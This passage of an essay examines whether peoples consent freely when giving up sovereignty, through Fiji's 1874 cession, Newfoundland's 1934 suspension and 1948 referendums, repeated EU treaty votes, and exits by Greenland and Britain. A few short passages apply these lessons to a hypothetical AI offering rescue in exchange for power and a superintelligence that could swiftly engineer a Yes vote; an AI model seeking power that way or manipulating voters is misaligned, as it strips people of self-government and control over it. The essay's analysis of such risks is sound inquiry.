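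That conclusion is open to question. London's instructions to the commissioners had listed other options, including giving the British consul a magistrate's powers over British subjects in Fiji. The commissioners expected the settlers to accept this gladly, though it would have needed a warship to back it up. Lord Carnarvon, the colonial secretary, dismissed it as a stopgap. He may have been right, but much of the danger came from British settlers, whom Britain could have tried to restrain without annexing Fiji.

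The chiefs attached conditions to their offer, in 19 articles drafted by Thurston that set out their titles and salaries and preserved existing rights to land. Carnarvon told the House of Lords in July that Fiji would be impossible to govern on such terms, and sent Sir Hercules Robinson, the governor of New South Wales, to ask for an unconditional cession. *The Cession of Fiji*, a newspaper report on Papers Past, reports that Robinson told Cakobau during their talks in September that it was "merely a question of yes or no". Robinson promised that the Queen's government would deal generously with the chiefs and take over Cakobau's personal debts.

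Cakobau said he had never liked the conditions. He explained that a chief who gives away a canoe does not tell the new owner when to sail it or what rope to use. The chief gives it outright and trusts the other chief to give him the return they both know he expects. Cakobau added that Fiji would otherwise drift like wood on the sea until some passer-by picked it up. If the reporter and interpreter got him right, he understood the bargain well. But a chief who gives this way has no remedy if the other chief is ungenerous.

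### Who signed for Fiji

Cakobau and other chiefs signed the Deed of Cession on 10 October 1874. According to The Waka Maori's *Annexation of Fiji*, Ma'afu and the chief of Cakaudrove signed afterwards aboard a British warship, bringing the number of signatories to thirteen. The deed, reproduced in PacLII's *The Deed of Cession of Fiji to Great Britain*, gave the Queen full sovereignty and let her choose the form of government. Robinson promised to recognise the chiefs' rights only as far as British sovereignty and colonial government allowed. The interpreter read a Fijian translation aloud and certified that the chiefs had understood it, so the cession does fairly well on the test of shared terms.

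The Fijian cession does much worse on mandate. The thirteen chiefs claimed to cede all the islands and the roughly 140,000 Fijians living there. *Signing of the Deed of Cession*, in The Fiji Times, notes that three of the signatories came from Bau and nearly all were maritime chiefs. Goodenough and Layard had reported that the chiefs had full authority to cede Fiji and that ordinary people wanted annexation even more than the high chiefs did, but they admitted that people were generally unwilling to contradict a superior chief. Their report also said that no chief could dispose of his people's land without the people's consent, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the chiefs had the authority to cede the country's government.

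The hill peoples of Viti Levu, Fiji's largest island, had the best reason to complain. Estimates of their number ranged from 7,000 to 20,000, and many had never accepted Cakobau's rule. Schenck's copy of the commissioners' report includes a plan for "the subjugation of the mountaineers" in case friendlier methods failed. British officials therefore knew, before they accepted the cession, that they might have to enforce it against people who had not agreed to it.

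### The epidemic, the war and the land

Cakobau visited Sydney after the cession, and his party brought measles home on a ship that officials failed to quarantine. The disease killed nearly a quarter of all Fijians in 1875, according to *‘Microcosm of the Pacific’*, a history of Fiji's medical school. Hill chiefs who had come to the coast to meet the new administration carried the infection inland. People there had not chosen the new government, and the epidemic was their introduction to it. Many suspected the British of spreading measles deliberately. Nobody had, and the disease might have reached Fiji anyway.

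In 1876 some Fijians attacked Christian villages that had accepted British rule. The governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, sent a mostly Fijian force that burned settlements and executed leaders of the rising. Robert Nicole's *Disturbing History* (2011) treats the rising as organized resistance, while older accounts describe the colony as orderly and benevolent.

Gordon's land policy is a good argument for the cession. Under clause 4 of the deed, the Crown could have claimed any land that Fijians were not using and would probably not need. Gordon instead treated nearly all land outside valid settler claims as Fijian property, and barred Fijians from selling it to anyone except the Crown. Indigenous Fijians still own well over four fifths of the country's land, while the Māori lost most of theirs. If settlers had gone on governing in Cakobau's name, Fijians would probably have lost far more land.

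The outcome depended heavily on Gordon. A later governor reopened land sales in 1905, and London stopped them a few years later, after Gordon protested in the House of Lords. Fijians could not have enforced the policy themselves, and they did not welcome all of it. *The People Versus the Commission* (Nicole 2014) describes decades of everyday resistance by Fijians to the registration of their land. Gordon also limited planters' use of Fijian labour, so the colony brought in indentured workers from India from 1879. By 1946 Indians outnumbered Fijians, but most Indian farmers had to rent their land. Fiji became independent in 1970, 96 years after the cession.

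### Newfoundland's rest from politics

Newfoundland was a dominion, a self-governing country under the British crown with a status like Canada's. By 1933 it had fewer than 300,000 people and a public debt of almost $100 million, and interest took more than half of government revenue. The government had borrowed to build a railway and fight the First World War, and then the Depression ruined the market for fish.

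The prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, proposed a partial default, which would have temporarily reduced debt payments. Britain and Canada moved at once to prevent it, according to Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*. Canada feared for its banks and its dollar, which Newfoundland also used, while Britain feared for the credit of the whole empire. Both countries helped with payments while a royal commission under Lord Amulree investigated.

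Amulree's report called the debt "wholly beyond the country's capacity", as Papers Past's *Drastic Reform* reported at the time. It blamed corruption and mismanagement and recommended that Newfoundland take "a rest from politics". Under its plan, Britain would take responsibility for the finances, and an appointed commission would govern until the country could support itself. Corruption was real, but it had not caused the world Depression, and Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage cautions that the report stressed political corruption to justify suspending self-government.

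The press and most of the public seem to have welcomed the plan. In November 1933 the legislature asked the Crown to suspend the constitution, and on 16 February 1934 a governor and six commissioners, three British and three from Newfoundland, took over. Long notes in a thesis that the plan made no provision for popular approval and kept no elections of any kind. Alderdice had promised in the 1932 campaign that voters would have the final say on any such change, but they were not asked, so the legislature acted against its mandate.

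Britain promised to restore self-government when Newfoundland was "self-supporting" again and its people requested it. But the British act did not define "self-supporting", and without a legislature the people had no recognised way to make the request. American and Canadian bases brought prosperity during the Second World War, and the government ran surpluses from about 1941, but Britain put off any change until after the war. Newfoundland held no general election for fourteen years, and the commission governed for fifteen.

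### Whether hardship cancels consent

There is a practical case for holding nations to what they agree to in desperation, just as Hume thought a wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee is bound to pay it. If a desperate people could not bind itself, nobody could rescue it and rely on the agreed terms, so it would have less to bargain with. It would also be condescending to treat the decisions of Cakobau or the Newfoundland legislators as void merely because they were frightened, when they had good reason to be.

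The objection is that people facing ruin will accept almost anything, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the terms are fair. Courts have faced this problem in salvage cases. In a 1903 case, a tug master had demanded £1,000 before he would throw a rope to a ship in danger, and the ship's captain had agreed. An English court set the agreement aside and awarded £200, which paid the tug master for the rescue without letting him charge whatever a frightened captain would agree to.

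This suggests that consent given in hardship still counts, but can authorize less. Rescuers can fairly ask for the powers the rescue requires, and keep them until it is finished. Their claim is weaker if they helped cause the danger or blocked another way out. Fiji needed courts and police that could control the settlers, but Britain took permanent sovereignty over everyone. Newfoundland's bargain was better, because Britain provided money and promised to restore self-government. But Britain had blocked default, the main alternative, and it kept power for years after Newfoundland's financial crisis had ended.

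An AI that offered to avert a disaster in exchange for power would raise the same questions. Someone other than the AI would have to judge when the emergency was over, because in Newfoundland London controlled that decision, which made the promised return of self-government uncertain.

### The National Convention and the ballot

On 21 June 1946 Newfoundlanders elected a 45-member National Convention to recommend which forms of government to put to a referendum. Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage reports that turnout was about 60 percent in St. John's and low in most other districts. Labrador voted for the first time.

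Joseph Smallwood, a broadcaster, led the campaign for confederation, or joining Canada as a province. On 28 January 1948 the National Convention rejected his motion to put confederation on the ballot by 29 votes to 16. According to *Negotiating Final Terms of Union with Canada*, the Convention recommended only responsible government (the elected self-government that Newfoundland had before 1934) and continued rule by the commission. The Convention's record lists 28 members who preferred responsible government and none who preferred the commission. The Convention therefore recommended an option that no member favoured, while leaving out confederation, which a large minority supported.

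Smallwood's supporters collected tens of thousands of names in protest, and on 11 March London announced that confederation would be on the ballot. According to Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *The 1948 Referendums*, this surprised the anti-confederates, who had not expected Britain to disregard the Convention. They had reason to object, since Britain had set up an elected body for this purpose and then overruled it. But the Convention's job was to advise, and adding an option took nothing away from voters who disliked it.

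### Two referendums with different leaders

If no option won a majority, voters would choose between the top two in a second referendum.

| Vote in 1948 | Responsible government | Confederation | Commission for five more years | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 69,400 (44.6%) | 64,066 (41.1%) | 22,311 (14.3%) | 88% |
| 22 July | 71,334 (47.7%) | 78,323 (52.3%) | Not on the ballot | 85% |

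Responsible government led the first vote and lost the second because most of the commission's supporters preferred joining Canada to independence. Confederation gained 14,257 votes between the two rounds and responsible government gained 1,934, while total votes fell by 6,120. If everyone else voted the same way both times, nearly two thirds of the commission's supporters switched to confederation, fewer than one in ten switched to responsible government, and the rest did not vote.

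The switch made sense. The Hub quotes Smallwood's argument that confederation offered both security and democracy, while the commission offered only security and responsible government only democracy. Canada paid family allowances and old-age pensions, which mattered a great deal to fishing families who remembered the Depression. Opponents of confederation were split between the Responsible Government League, which wanted the old constitution back, and a rival party that wanted economic union with the United States. The League warned of heavy Canadian taxes, and Blake (2018), in *Newfoundland’s 1948 Referendum*, criticizes referendums in general for encouraging appeals to fear and distorted claims. Both campaigns used fear, but voters heard the arguments of both sides.

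Newfoundland's July vote split sharply by region. On the Avalon Peninsula, which includes St. John's, 66 percent voted for responsible government, while elsewhere 70 percent voted for confederation. Religion also mattered. The Catholic Church wanted responsible government restored before any discussion of joining Canada, partly to protect its schools, and most districts with a Catholic majority voted for responsible government. Shortly before the July vote, leaders of the Protestant Orange Order urged members to resist Catholic influence, in a letter that Fitzgerald reprints. But the two Catholic-majority districts that chose confederation, Placentia West and St. George's–Port au Port, were off the Avalon, so distance from St. John's and its merchants probably influenced voters too.

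### The charge of conspiracy

Some Newfoundlanders have long believed that Britain and Canada arranged the result. Government archives support part of the charge. In September 1945, before London announced the Convention, Alexander Clutterbuck, a British official who had been the Amulree commission's secretary, held confidential talks in Ottawa about bringing Newfoundland into Canada. Both governments wanted this. Britain was short of dollars and wanted to stop paying for Newfoundland, and Canada wanted control of Gander airport and its Atlantic approaches. In 1947 Britain told a delegation from the Convention not to expect financial help if Newfoundland governed itself again.

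The two governments therefore favoured one side and made the other look riskier. This is far from proof that they rigged the vote, and historians have found no order to falsify the count. Officials willing to invent a majority would also have had little reason to report in June that confederation had lost.

The better complaint is that Newfoundland joined Canada without first regaining self-government. Britain had promised to restore it, and a restored legislature could have bargained with Canada as one government with another. Instead, after the vote, the governor appointed a delegation to settle the final terms. One of its seven members, Chesley Crosbie, refused to sign. No Newfoundland legislature ever approved the union, which took effect on 31 March 1949. Still, voters who wanted self-government first could vote for it in July, and almost half did.

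### The 1948 vote on the nine tests

| Test | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Honest count | Pass | The ballot was secret, and there is no good evidence of fraud |
| Open outcome | Pass | The leading option changed between rounds |
| Freedom from force | Pass | No army or police threatened voters on either side |
| Open choice | Mostly pass | Voters had three options, including the status quo, but not economic union with the United States |
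| Mandate | Mostly pass | Voters decided for themselves, but an unelected delegation settled the details |
| Shared terms | Mostly pass | Canada had published its offer, but negotiators finished it after the vote |
| Tolerable alternative | Mostly pass | The treasury had a surplus, but self-government meant no promise of British aid |
| Effective refusal | Pass | A majority for responsible government was supposed to bring it back |
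| Revocability | Fail | The terms of union gave no right to leave |

Newfoundland's 1948 vote passes the test of effective refusal only if Britain would have kept its word and accepted a refusal, which was never tested because voters chose to join Canada. The judgement that voters had a tolerable alternative is also debatable, because many feared another Depression. But such fear is a normal part of political choice, and Newfoundland in 1948 was far from the near-bankruptcy of 1933. This was one of the freest votes in which a people has given up the chance of separate statehood.

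Newfoundland's 1948 vote to join Canada is weaker evidence that people freely give up governing themselves. Newfoundlanders had no elected government at the time, and by joining Canada they gained a provincial legislature and seven seats in the federal House of Commons. The option closest to AI rule was five more years under appointed administrators whom voters could not remove. Newfoundlanders had lived under such a government for fourteen years, and 14 percent of voters chose to keep it.

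## European treaties put to a second vote or rewritten after a rejection

Newfoundland's voters never tested whether Britain would accept a refusal. Voters in the European Union (EU) have refused several times in free and honest referendums, so we can see how governments responded. Danes rejected a treaty in 1992, and the Irish rejected one in 2001 and another in 2008. Each time the government got some concessions, asked again within a year and a half, and won. After French and Dutch voters rejected a treaty in 2005, governments moved most of its contents into a new one, and nearly all of them ratified it through their parliaments. These treaties extended pooled sovereignty, but every member remained a state, so voters gave up much less than the Fijians had.

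Each treaty amended earlier agreements between independent states, so it could bind only states that had accepted it. Under the EU's amendment rules, it took effect only after every member state had ratified it by its own constitutional procedure. A No vote in one country could therefore block the treaty for all of them.

*The Puzzle of Double Referendums in the European Union* (Atikcan, 2015) gives the results of the repeated votes and uses interviews with 38 Danish and Irish campaigners to explain them.

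| Country and treaty | Date | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Maastricht | 2 June 1992 | 49.3% | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| Denmark, Maastricht | 18 May 1993 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 86.5% |
| Ireland, Nice | 7 June 2001 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 34.8% |
| Ireland, Nice | 19 October 2002 | 62.9% | 37.1% | 49.5% |
| Ireland, Lisbon | 12 June 2008 | 46.6% | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Ireland, Lisbon | 2 October 2009 | 67.1% | 32.9% | 59% |

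### Denmark and the Maastricht Treaty

The Maastricht Treaty turned the European Community into the European Union and set a timetable for a single currency. Danes rejected it by fewer than 50,000 votes, but the result was binding. Under the Danish constitution, parliament cannot overrule a No majority that includes more than 30 percent of eligible voters, and about 42 percent of them had voted No.

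The other governments would not renegotiate the treaty. The European Council's *Conclusions of the Presidency* (1992), issued after the members' leaders met in Edinburgh that December, reaffirmed that all twelve members should ratify the existing text. But seven of the eight parties in the Danish parliament, including the Socialist People's Party, which had campaigned for a No, had by then agreed on a list of demands. At Edinburgh the leaders gave Denmark special terms, usually called opt-outs, on EU citizenship, the single currency, defence, and justice and home affairs.

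Danish opponents replied that not a comma of the treaty had changed, and they were right about the text. John Major, the British prime minister and chair of the summit, said in *Mr Major's Joint Doorstep Interview with M Jacques Delors* (John Major Archive, 1992) that the decision was legally binding but did not require changing the treaty. Parts of the decision gave Denmark nothing new. The British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1993) that the section on citizenship interpreted the treaty in a way that was true for every member, and the Maastricht Treaty had already allowed Denmark to stay out of the single currency.

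The opt-outs mattered more in later years, because Danish politicians promised not to give any of them up without another referendum. Statistics Denmark lists three such votes. Danes refused to adopt the euro in 2000 or loosen the justice opt-out in 2015, but voted to end the defence opt-out in 2022. Governments respected both refusals, and Denmark still uses the krone. The second Maastricht vote therefore gave Danes more chances to say No than the 1992 treaty would have.

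Surveys suggest that the new terms changed the result. Of those who voted No in 1992, 24 percent thought the 1993 vote raised a new issue, and 40 percent of that group switched to Yes. These switchers made up about 5 percent of all voters, enough by themselves to produce a Yes majority.

Fear of exclusion also helped the Yes side. Half of the No voters of 1992 said they would have voted Yes if they had expected a break with the Community, and in 1993 the Yes campaign encouraged them to expect one. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, foreign minister in 1992, told Atikcan he had argued that Denmark would have to leave if it voted No. The other members had no legal power to expel Denmark, though they could have made a new treaty without it. The share of voters who feared exclusion rose from 14 to 21 percent.

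### Ireland and the Treaty of Nice

Ireland amends its constitution to ratify major EU treaties, and only the voters can approve an amendment. The Treaty of Nice prepared the EU's institutions for a large group of new members, mostly former communist countries. Irish voters rejected it in June 2001, in a referendum in which barely a third of the electorate voted. No voters most often cited a lack of information (39 percent), while 16 percent mentioned loss of sovereignty and 12 percent mentioned neutrality and military matters.

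In June 2002, at Seville, EU leaders declared that the Treaty of Nice did not affect Ireland's military neutrality. The declaration did not change the treaty, but the Irish government changed the constitutional amendment it put to voters. Unlike the amendment rejected in 2001, the one on the 2002 ballot barred Ireland from joining an EU common defence, so any government that wanted to join one would have to hold another referendum.

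Supporters of the treaty, who had hardly campaigned in 2001, now warned that a No vote would lead to job losses and unfairly shut out poorer countries. The government also stopped the Referendum Commission, a public body that informs voters, from presenting the arguments for and against. Opponents of the treaty had found those presentations valuable in 2001, so the change made the second campaign less fair than the first.

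Between the 2001 and 2002 votes, the No vote fell only from about 19 percent of the electorate to 18 percent, while the Yes vote rose from 16 percent to 31 percent. The political scientist Sara Hobolt, whose work Atikcan cites, estimated that 58 percent of the people who moved to Yes had not voted in 2001 and 42 percent had voted No. If so, new No voters must have replaced most of those who switched. The 2002 result therefore depended at least as much on people who had not voted in 2001 as on people who changed their minds.

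### The Constitutional Treaty and its replacement

In 2004 EU leaders signed a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe. Spain voted first, in February 2005, and approved it with 77 percent in favor on a turnout of 42 percent. France rejected it on 29 May with 54.7 percent against on a turnout of 69.4 percent, and the Netherlands rejected it three days later with 61.5 percent against on a turnout of 63.3 percent. The treaty never took effect. The British website Daily Globe lists both rejections among referendums that politicians simply ignored, which is wrong about the treaty itself but a fairer description of what happened to its contents.

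In December 2007 the leaders signed the Lisbon Treaty. A comparison of the two texts shows how much survived.

| Subject | Constitutional Treaty | Lisbon Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One text replacing the earlier treaties | Amendments to the earlier treaties |
| Flag, anthem and motto | In an article | Absent, though the EU still uses them |
| Priority of EU law over national law | In an article | In an attached declaration |
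| Charter of Fundamental Rights | Part of the text | A separate document with the same legal force |
| Head of foreign policy | Union Minister for Foreign Affairs | Much the same job, with the title High Representative |
| Full-time president of the European Council | Yes | Yes |
| Usual majority among governments | 55 percent of states with 65 percent of the population, from 2009 | The same, from 2014 |
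| Time for national parliaments to object to a draft law | Six weeks | Eight weeks |
| Right to leave the EU | Yes | Yes |

In October 2007 the European Scrutiny Committee of the British House of Commons called the framework of the Lisbon Treaty "substantially equivalent" to that of the rejected constitution. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who had led the drafting of the constitution, wrote that the tools were the same and only their order in the toolbox had changed. By contrast, the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, advised that the new treaty had lost its constitutional character, and the Dutch government decided against another referendum.

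The changes only partly met voters' objections. In EU surveys after the 2005 votes, French No voters most often mentioned jobs and the economy, while Dutch No voters most often mentioned a lack of information, followed by loss of sovereignty. Removing the flag and the word "constitution" made the treaty look less like the founding of a European state, which may have reassured some of the Dutch. The French got little, since the leaders removed undistorted competition from the list of the Union's aims at President Nicolas Sarkozy's request, but kept the principle in force through an attached protocol.

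Sarkozy had a better claim to a mandate than his critics allow. During the 2007 presidential campaign, he said he would negotiate a shorter treaty and have parliament ratify it, while his opponent, Ségolène Royal, promised a referendum. He won with 53 percent of the vote. But people choose a president for many reasons, so his victory was weak evidence that voters had changed their minds about the specific treaty they had rejected two years earlier. If the government believed they had, it could have held another referendum. The Venice Commission later set a rule against adopting a rejected text without another referendum, but a government can easily get around it by rewriting the text.

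### Ireland and the Lisbon Treaty

Ireland was the only member to hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, and voters rejected it in June 2008. Some No campaigners had argued that Ireland could get a better deal by refusing, as it had after the Nice vote, and they turned out to be right. The other members agreed to a real change for the whole Union, letting every country keep its own member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, although the treaty provided for a smaller Commission. Ireland also received guarantees on taxation, abortion, neutrality and workers' rights, which mostly confirmed that the treaty did not do what opponents had said it would. Governments later put the main guarantees into a binding protocol.

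Most Irish voters believed the guarantees. In a survey after the 2009 vote, 87 percent thought Ireland would keep its commissioner and 82 percent thought it would keep control of its abortion laws. Even among those who voted No, the figures were 79 and 74 percent. People who had voted No in 2008 because of worries about neutrality were more likely than other No voters to switch to Yes.

The financial crisis probably mattered as much. Ireland's economy collapsed between the two votes, and the Yes campaign offered a choice between "ruin" and "recovery". About a quarter of the No voters of 2008 switched to Yes, and the main reason they and former abstainers gave was that the Lisbon Treaty would help the economy. The treaty had little to do with Irish banks, but a second No might well have hurt lenders' confidence in Ireland. The government also closed the National Forum on Europe, whose public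 debates around the country had been one of the No side's main platforms.

Atikcan warns that such surveys cannot prove that the campaigns caused the switch, because few followed the same people from one vote to the next.

### The charge that governments ask until voters say Yes

Joe Higgins, an Irish Socialist politician, asked how democratic it was to make people vote until they delivered the right result. The charge can be set out as an argument:

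1. People consent to a transfer of power only if their refusal would have stopped it.
2. After a No, governments ask again or find a way to proceed without asking.
3. After a Yes, governments do not ask again.
4. The process can therefore end only in a Yes.

So the final Yes does not show that people consented.

The worry behind this argument is partly mathematical. Suppose opinion fluctuates, so that a proposal has a 40 percent chance of winning on any given day. A government that can hold three separate votes and keep the first Yes then has a 78 percent chance of winning.

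Defenders of the repeat votes can answer that the later majorities, of 57, 63 and 67 percent, were too large to be explained by a lucky day. Turnout also rose all three times, sharply in Ireland's vote on Nice, so the later results had a better claim to represent the country. Fewer than one in five of the Irish electorate had voted No to Nice in 2001. Danish and Irish voters could also have refused again, in secret and without danger, and their governments would then have found it very hard to ask a third time.

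Voting again can also be good democratic practice. Rose, in *Voting once or voting twice?*, argues that when people vote on a principle and the government works out the details later, they should get a second referendum so they can change their minds. This is a good argument for a second vote after a Yes, but a weaker one for the Danish and Irish repeats, because those voters had a finished treaty the first time.

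Richard Corbett, a senior EU official, offered a different defence. He asked why 26 countries that had said Yes should lose their treaty because one had said No. He thought it reasonable to ask the country that had refused what was wrong and try to fix it. He was right about that, and the talks produced the decision on commissioners. But members had agreed that each of them could block a treaty, so the 26 had a right to propose something else but no right to Ireland's consent.

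The pressure on small countries is harder to defend. Jacob Buksti, a Danish Social Democrat, told Atikcan that a No vote is a problem for the country if it is small and for the Union if it is big. Danish and Irish voters heard during the repeat campaigns that they might end up outside the Union. Much of this was a fair prediction of how other governments would react, and Norway shows that life outside the EU is bearable. Still, politicians on the Yes side deliberately made the consequences of a No look worse in the repeat votes than they had in the first.

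The third premise is nearly true. No government held a second referendum on Maastricht, Nice or Lisbon after winning the first. France's approval of Maastricht in September 1992 stood even though the margin, 51 percent to 49, was almost as thin as the Danish one. Spanish voters approved the Constitutional Treaty in 2005, and after it failed, Spain's parliament ratified Lisbon without another referendum. The closest case to a repeated Yes vote is Britain, where voters endorsed membership in 1975 and voted to leave in 2016. Those votes were 41 years apart, compared with less than a year between Denmark's rejection of Maastricht and its second vote.

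There is a good reason for some of this difference. A Yes changes the law, and other countries begin to rely on it. A No leaves things as they were, and a defeated proposal can usually be put forward again, just as a defeated bill can. But this is reassuring only if a Yes can be undone later. If it can't, opponents have to win every vote to prevent a change that supporters can make permanent by winning once.

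The charge is therefore weak against the Danish vote, where people gained lasting powers of refusal and used them. It is stronger against the Irish votes, because the government weakened sources of information that had helped its opponents. It is strongest against the handling of the French and Dutch refusals, because those voters stopped a treaty but were never asked whether the changes were enough.

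A vote on AI rule would need a limit, set in advance, on how soon the question could be asked again after a No, and people would need at least as good a chance to reconsider a Yes. Danish and Irish campaigners took months to find out which concessions would win over enough opponents. A superintelligence could probably find out within hours. To reverse Denmark's 1992 result, it would have had to persuade fewer than one voter in a hundred.

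### Refusals that held in Norway and Iceland

Norway's government negotiated terms of entry in 1972 and again in 1994, and voters rejected them both times. The No vote was 53.5 percent in 1972, on a turnout of 79 percent, and 52.2 percent in 1994, on a turnout of about 89 percent. Both referendums were legally only advisory, and both governments wanted a Yes, but they accepted the results. The second vote came 22 years after the first, with a new treaty to consider and a new generation of voters.

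Iceland applied to join the EU in 2009, during its banking crisis, and a Eurosceptic government later halted the talks. On 29 August 2026 Icelanders voted against resuming them. The government had planned the vote for 2027 but brought it forward after President Donald Trump threatened to take over nearby Greenland. According to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026), supporters also hoped that membership would lower inflation and stabilize the currency. Opponents wanted to protect Iceland's fisheries and pointed out that the country already had access to the EU's single market.

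The No side won by 52.8 percent to 47.2, on a turnout of 82.5 percent. Iceland Review's *Government Confirms Iceland Will Not Restart EU Accession Talks* (2026) notes that this vote, too, was only advisory. The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, had campaigned for Yes. The Brussels Times' *Iceland's prime minister calls EU rejection 'victory for democracy'* (2026) reports that she promised not to resume talks during the current parliamentary term, which runs until 2028.

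That promise binds only her government. Xinhua's *Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026) reports that Iceland had never formally withdrawn its 2009 application. After the vote, the foreign minister planned to discuss with a parliamentary committee whether to withdraw it. The New Union Post's *Iceland now has to decide what to do* (2026) reports a warning that this could become a political "tug of war". A later government could try again, but it would have to explain to voters why their answer no longer counted.

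All of these first refusals were narrow, and the Norwegians and Icelanders were no more determined than the Danes. The main difference is that Norway and Iceland were outside the Union, so their refusals had little effect on its members, while a Danish or Irish No held up a treaty that every other government wanted. This legal veto gave the Danes and the Irish more power than the Norwegians had, but it also gave other countries a reason to get their answer changed.

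Norway and Iceland also had a comfortable alternative to membership. Both belong to the European Economic Area, which gives them access to the single market but requires them to apply many EU rules that they have no vote in making. Their people kept the right to decide about membership, but staying out did not free them from the Union's influence. A country that voted against AI rule while its neighbours accepted it might similarly remain independent on paper but have to adapt to decisions that an AI had made for everyone else.

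## Taking sovereignty back

Norwegians and Icelanders refused to join the European Union, but people already in a union need a way to leave it. Greenland and the United Kingdom both left after referendums. Western Australia voted to leave Australia in 1933 but is still part of it.

### Why a right to leave changes what people agree to

People who join a union they can leave are agreeing to try it. They have to judge whether the risk is worth taking for some years, and they can correct a mistake. If nobody can leave, a Yes vote also commits people who have not been born, so voters must guess how the union will treat their grandchildren. A sensible person could accept the first arrangement and refuse the second, even if the ballot question were the same.

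A right to leave also makes staying better evidence of consent. Hume's sleeping passenger could not leave the ship, but a passenger who stays aboard at port after port, with money for another ticket, arguably does accept the captain's rule. Locke's objection about binding posterity is also much weaker, because each generation can decide again. But this holds only if people can leave without great hardship. They may come to rely on a union for trade, pensions and administration, so that a trial becomes a commitment without another vote.

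### Greenland's departure from the European Community

Denmark made its colony Greenland an integral part of the kingdom in 1953. Greenland's politicians later asked for a separate vote on joining the European Community, as Rebhan (2016) explains in *North Atlantic Euroscepticism*, but Denmark refused because Greenland, unlike the Faroe Islands, had no home rule. In the October 1972 referendum, officials counted Greenland's ballots together with everyone else's. Wendel-Hansen, in *“United in Diversity”?*, reports that 70.8 percent of Greenlanders voted No, while 63.4 percent of the whole electorate voted Yes. Greenland therefore joined with Denmark in 1973. The Faroese made their own decision and stayed out.

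The 1972 result strengthened the demand for home rule, which began in 1979 after 73 percent of Greenland's voters approved it. Lars Chemnitz, who led the island's council, wanted Greenland to remain in the Community but understood the complaint about Danish rule. He said in 1976 that people would have criticized Denmark even if it had solved Greenland's problems perfectly, "simply because we in Greenland did not make the decision ourselves".

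On 23 February 1982 Greenlanders voted to leave the European Community by 12,624 to 11,174, or 52.0 percent to 46.1, with the remaining ballots blank or spoiled. Rebhan notes that about 1,600 employees at American bases, who presumably favoured the Community, could not vote. Although they outnumbered the majority of 1,450, at the 75 percent turnout recorded elsewhere they would have cast only about 1,200 votes, too few to change the result. The main party that had campaigned to stay accepted the result.

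The Community's treaties had no procedure for leaving, so Denmark had to propose an amendment, which all ten members had to ratify. Italy worried about encouraging separatists at home, and West Germany's distant-water fleet got more than 60 percent of the value of its catch from Greenland's waters. In its 1983 opinion, *Status of Greenland*, the European Commission regretted the request and complained that people did not appreciate how much the Community had done for the island. It nevertheless recommended approval, provided that European boats could keep fishing there.

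Negotiations over fish took another year. In October 1983 Greenland's prime minister, Jonathan Motzfeldt, threatened to leave without an agreement. Under the settlement of February 1984, European boats kept roughly their old quotas, and Greenland got duty-free access for its fish and a yearly payment larger than all the Community grants it had received in 1981. Greenland left the Community on 1 February 1985, almost three years after the vote.

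Greenland is a good but limited example of a people taking power back peacefully. It recovered powers that its voters had never agreed to give up, it remained under Danish sovereignty, and any of the European Community's ten members could have blocked its departure. In September 2026 the European Union promised the island 200 million euros of investment, but NTB's *Grønlandsk nei til EU-medlemskap tross milliardinvestering* reports that Greenland's premier, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, still did not want to reverse the decision to leave.

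### Brexit and Article 50

The UK Parliament took the country into the Community on the same day that Greenland joined. In June 1975 voters endorsed membership by 67 percent to 33. The government's leaflet told them that membership would depend on Parliament's continuing assent, so they had reason to think the choice could be reversed. On 23 June 2016 voters chose to leave by 51.9 percent to 48.1. Nobody under 59 had been old enough to vote in 1975, so most of the electorate was deciding on membership for the first time.

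Article 50 of the EU treaty, in force since 2009, gives every member the right to leave and sets out the steps.

| What Article 50 provides | What happened in the British case |
|---|---|
| The member decides to leave under its own constitutional rules | After the referendum, the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's authority, which Parliament gave in March 2017 |
| It notifies the European Council, the body of EU leaders | Theresa May, the prime minister, sent the letter on 29 March 2017 |
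| The EU negotiates the terms of departure with it | The two sides agreed terms in November 2018, the House of Commons rejected them three times, and Boris Johnson's government agreed revised terms in October 2019 |
| The European Parliament consents, and a large majority of the remaining governments approve | Both approved the agreement in the last days of January 2020 |
| Membership ends when the agreement takes effect, or two years after the notice unless every government agrees to more time | The governments extended the deadline three times, and Britain left on 31 January 2020 |

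Britain took three years and seven months to leave the EU after its 2016 referendum, and then followed most EU rules for another eleven months without a vote on them. The EU could not refuse to let it go, but the two-year limit on negotiations put pressure on Britain, which had more to lose from leaving without terms and needed the consent of every other member for each delay. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member could cancel its notice on its own at any time before departure. A former member that wants to rejoin has to apply like any other country, and every member has to accept it.

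The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has assumed that leaving the EU will make productivity about 4 percent lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed, and trade about 15 percent lower. In a 2025 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that leaving had reduced national income by 6 to 8 percent by that year. The exact figures are doubtful because they depend on a comparison with a hypothetical Britain that stayed, and the pandemic began within weeks of departure. Most economists still agree that the cost has been substantial. Britain also agreed to pay its share of the EU's existing commitments, about £30 billion.

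YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?* found that 57 percent of Britons thought the country had been wrong to vote to leave. In More in Common's *Brexit 10 Years On* (2026), four in ten said leaving had made their daily lives worse, about four times as many as said it had improved them. YouGov found that 55 percent wanted to rejoin, but not if Britain would lose its former special terms. A later survey, YouGov's *Public opinion on a rejoin referendum*, found that the public would accept a vote on rejoining within five years but was split on whether returning should be a priority.

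Leaving a union can be hard to undo. When Britain left the European Union, it gave up an exemption from the euro and a rebate on its budget payments, and it would have to ask 27 governments to restore them. Regret over leaving does not show that voters should not have had the right to leave.

### Western Australia's vote to secede

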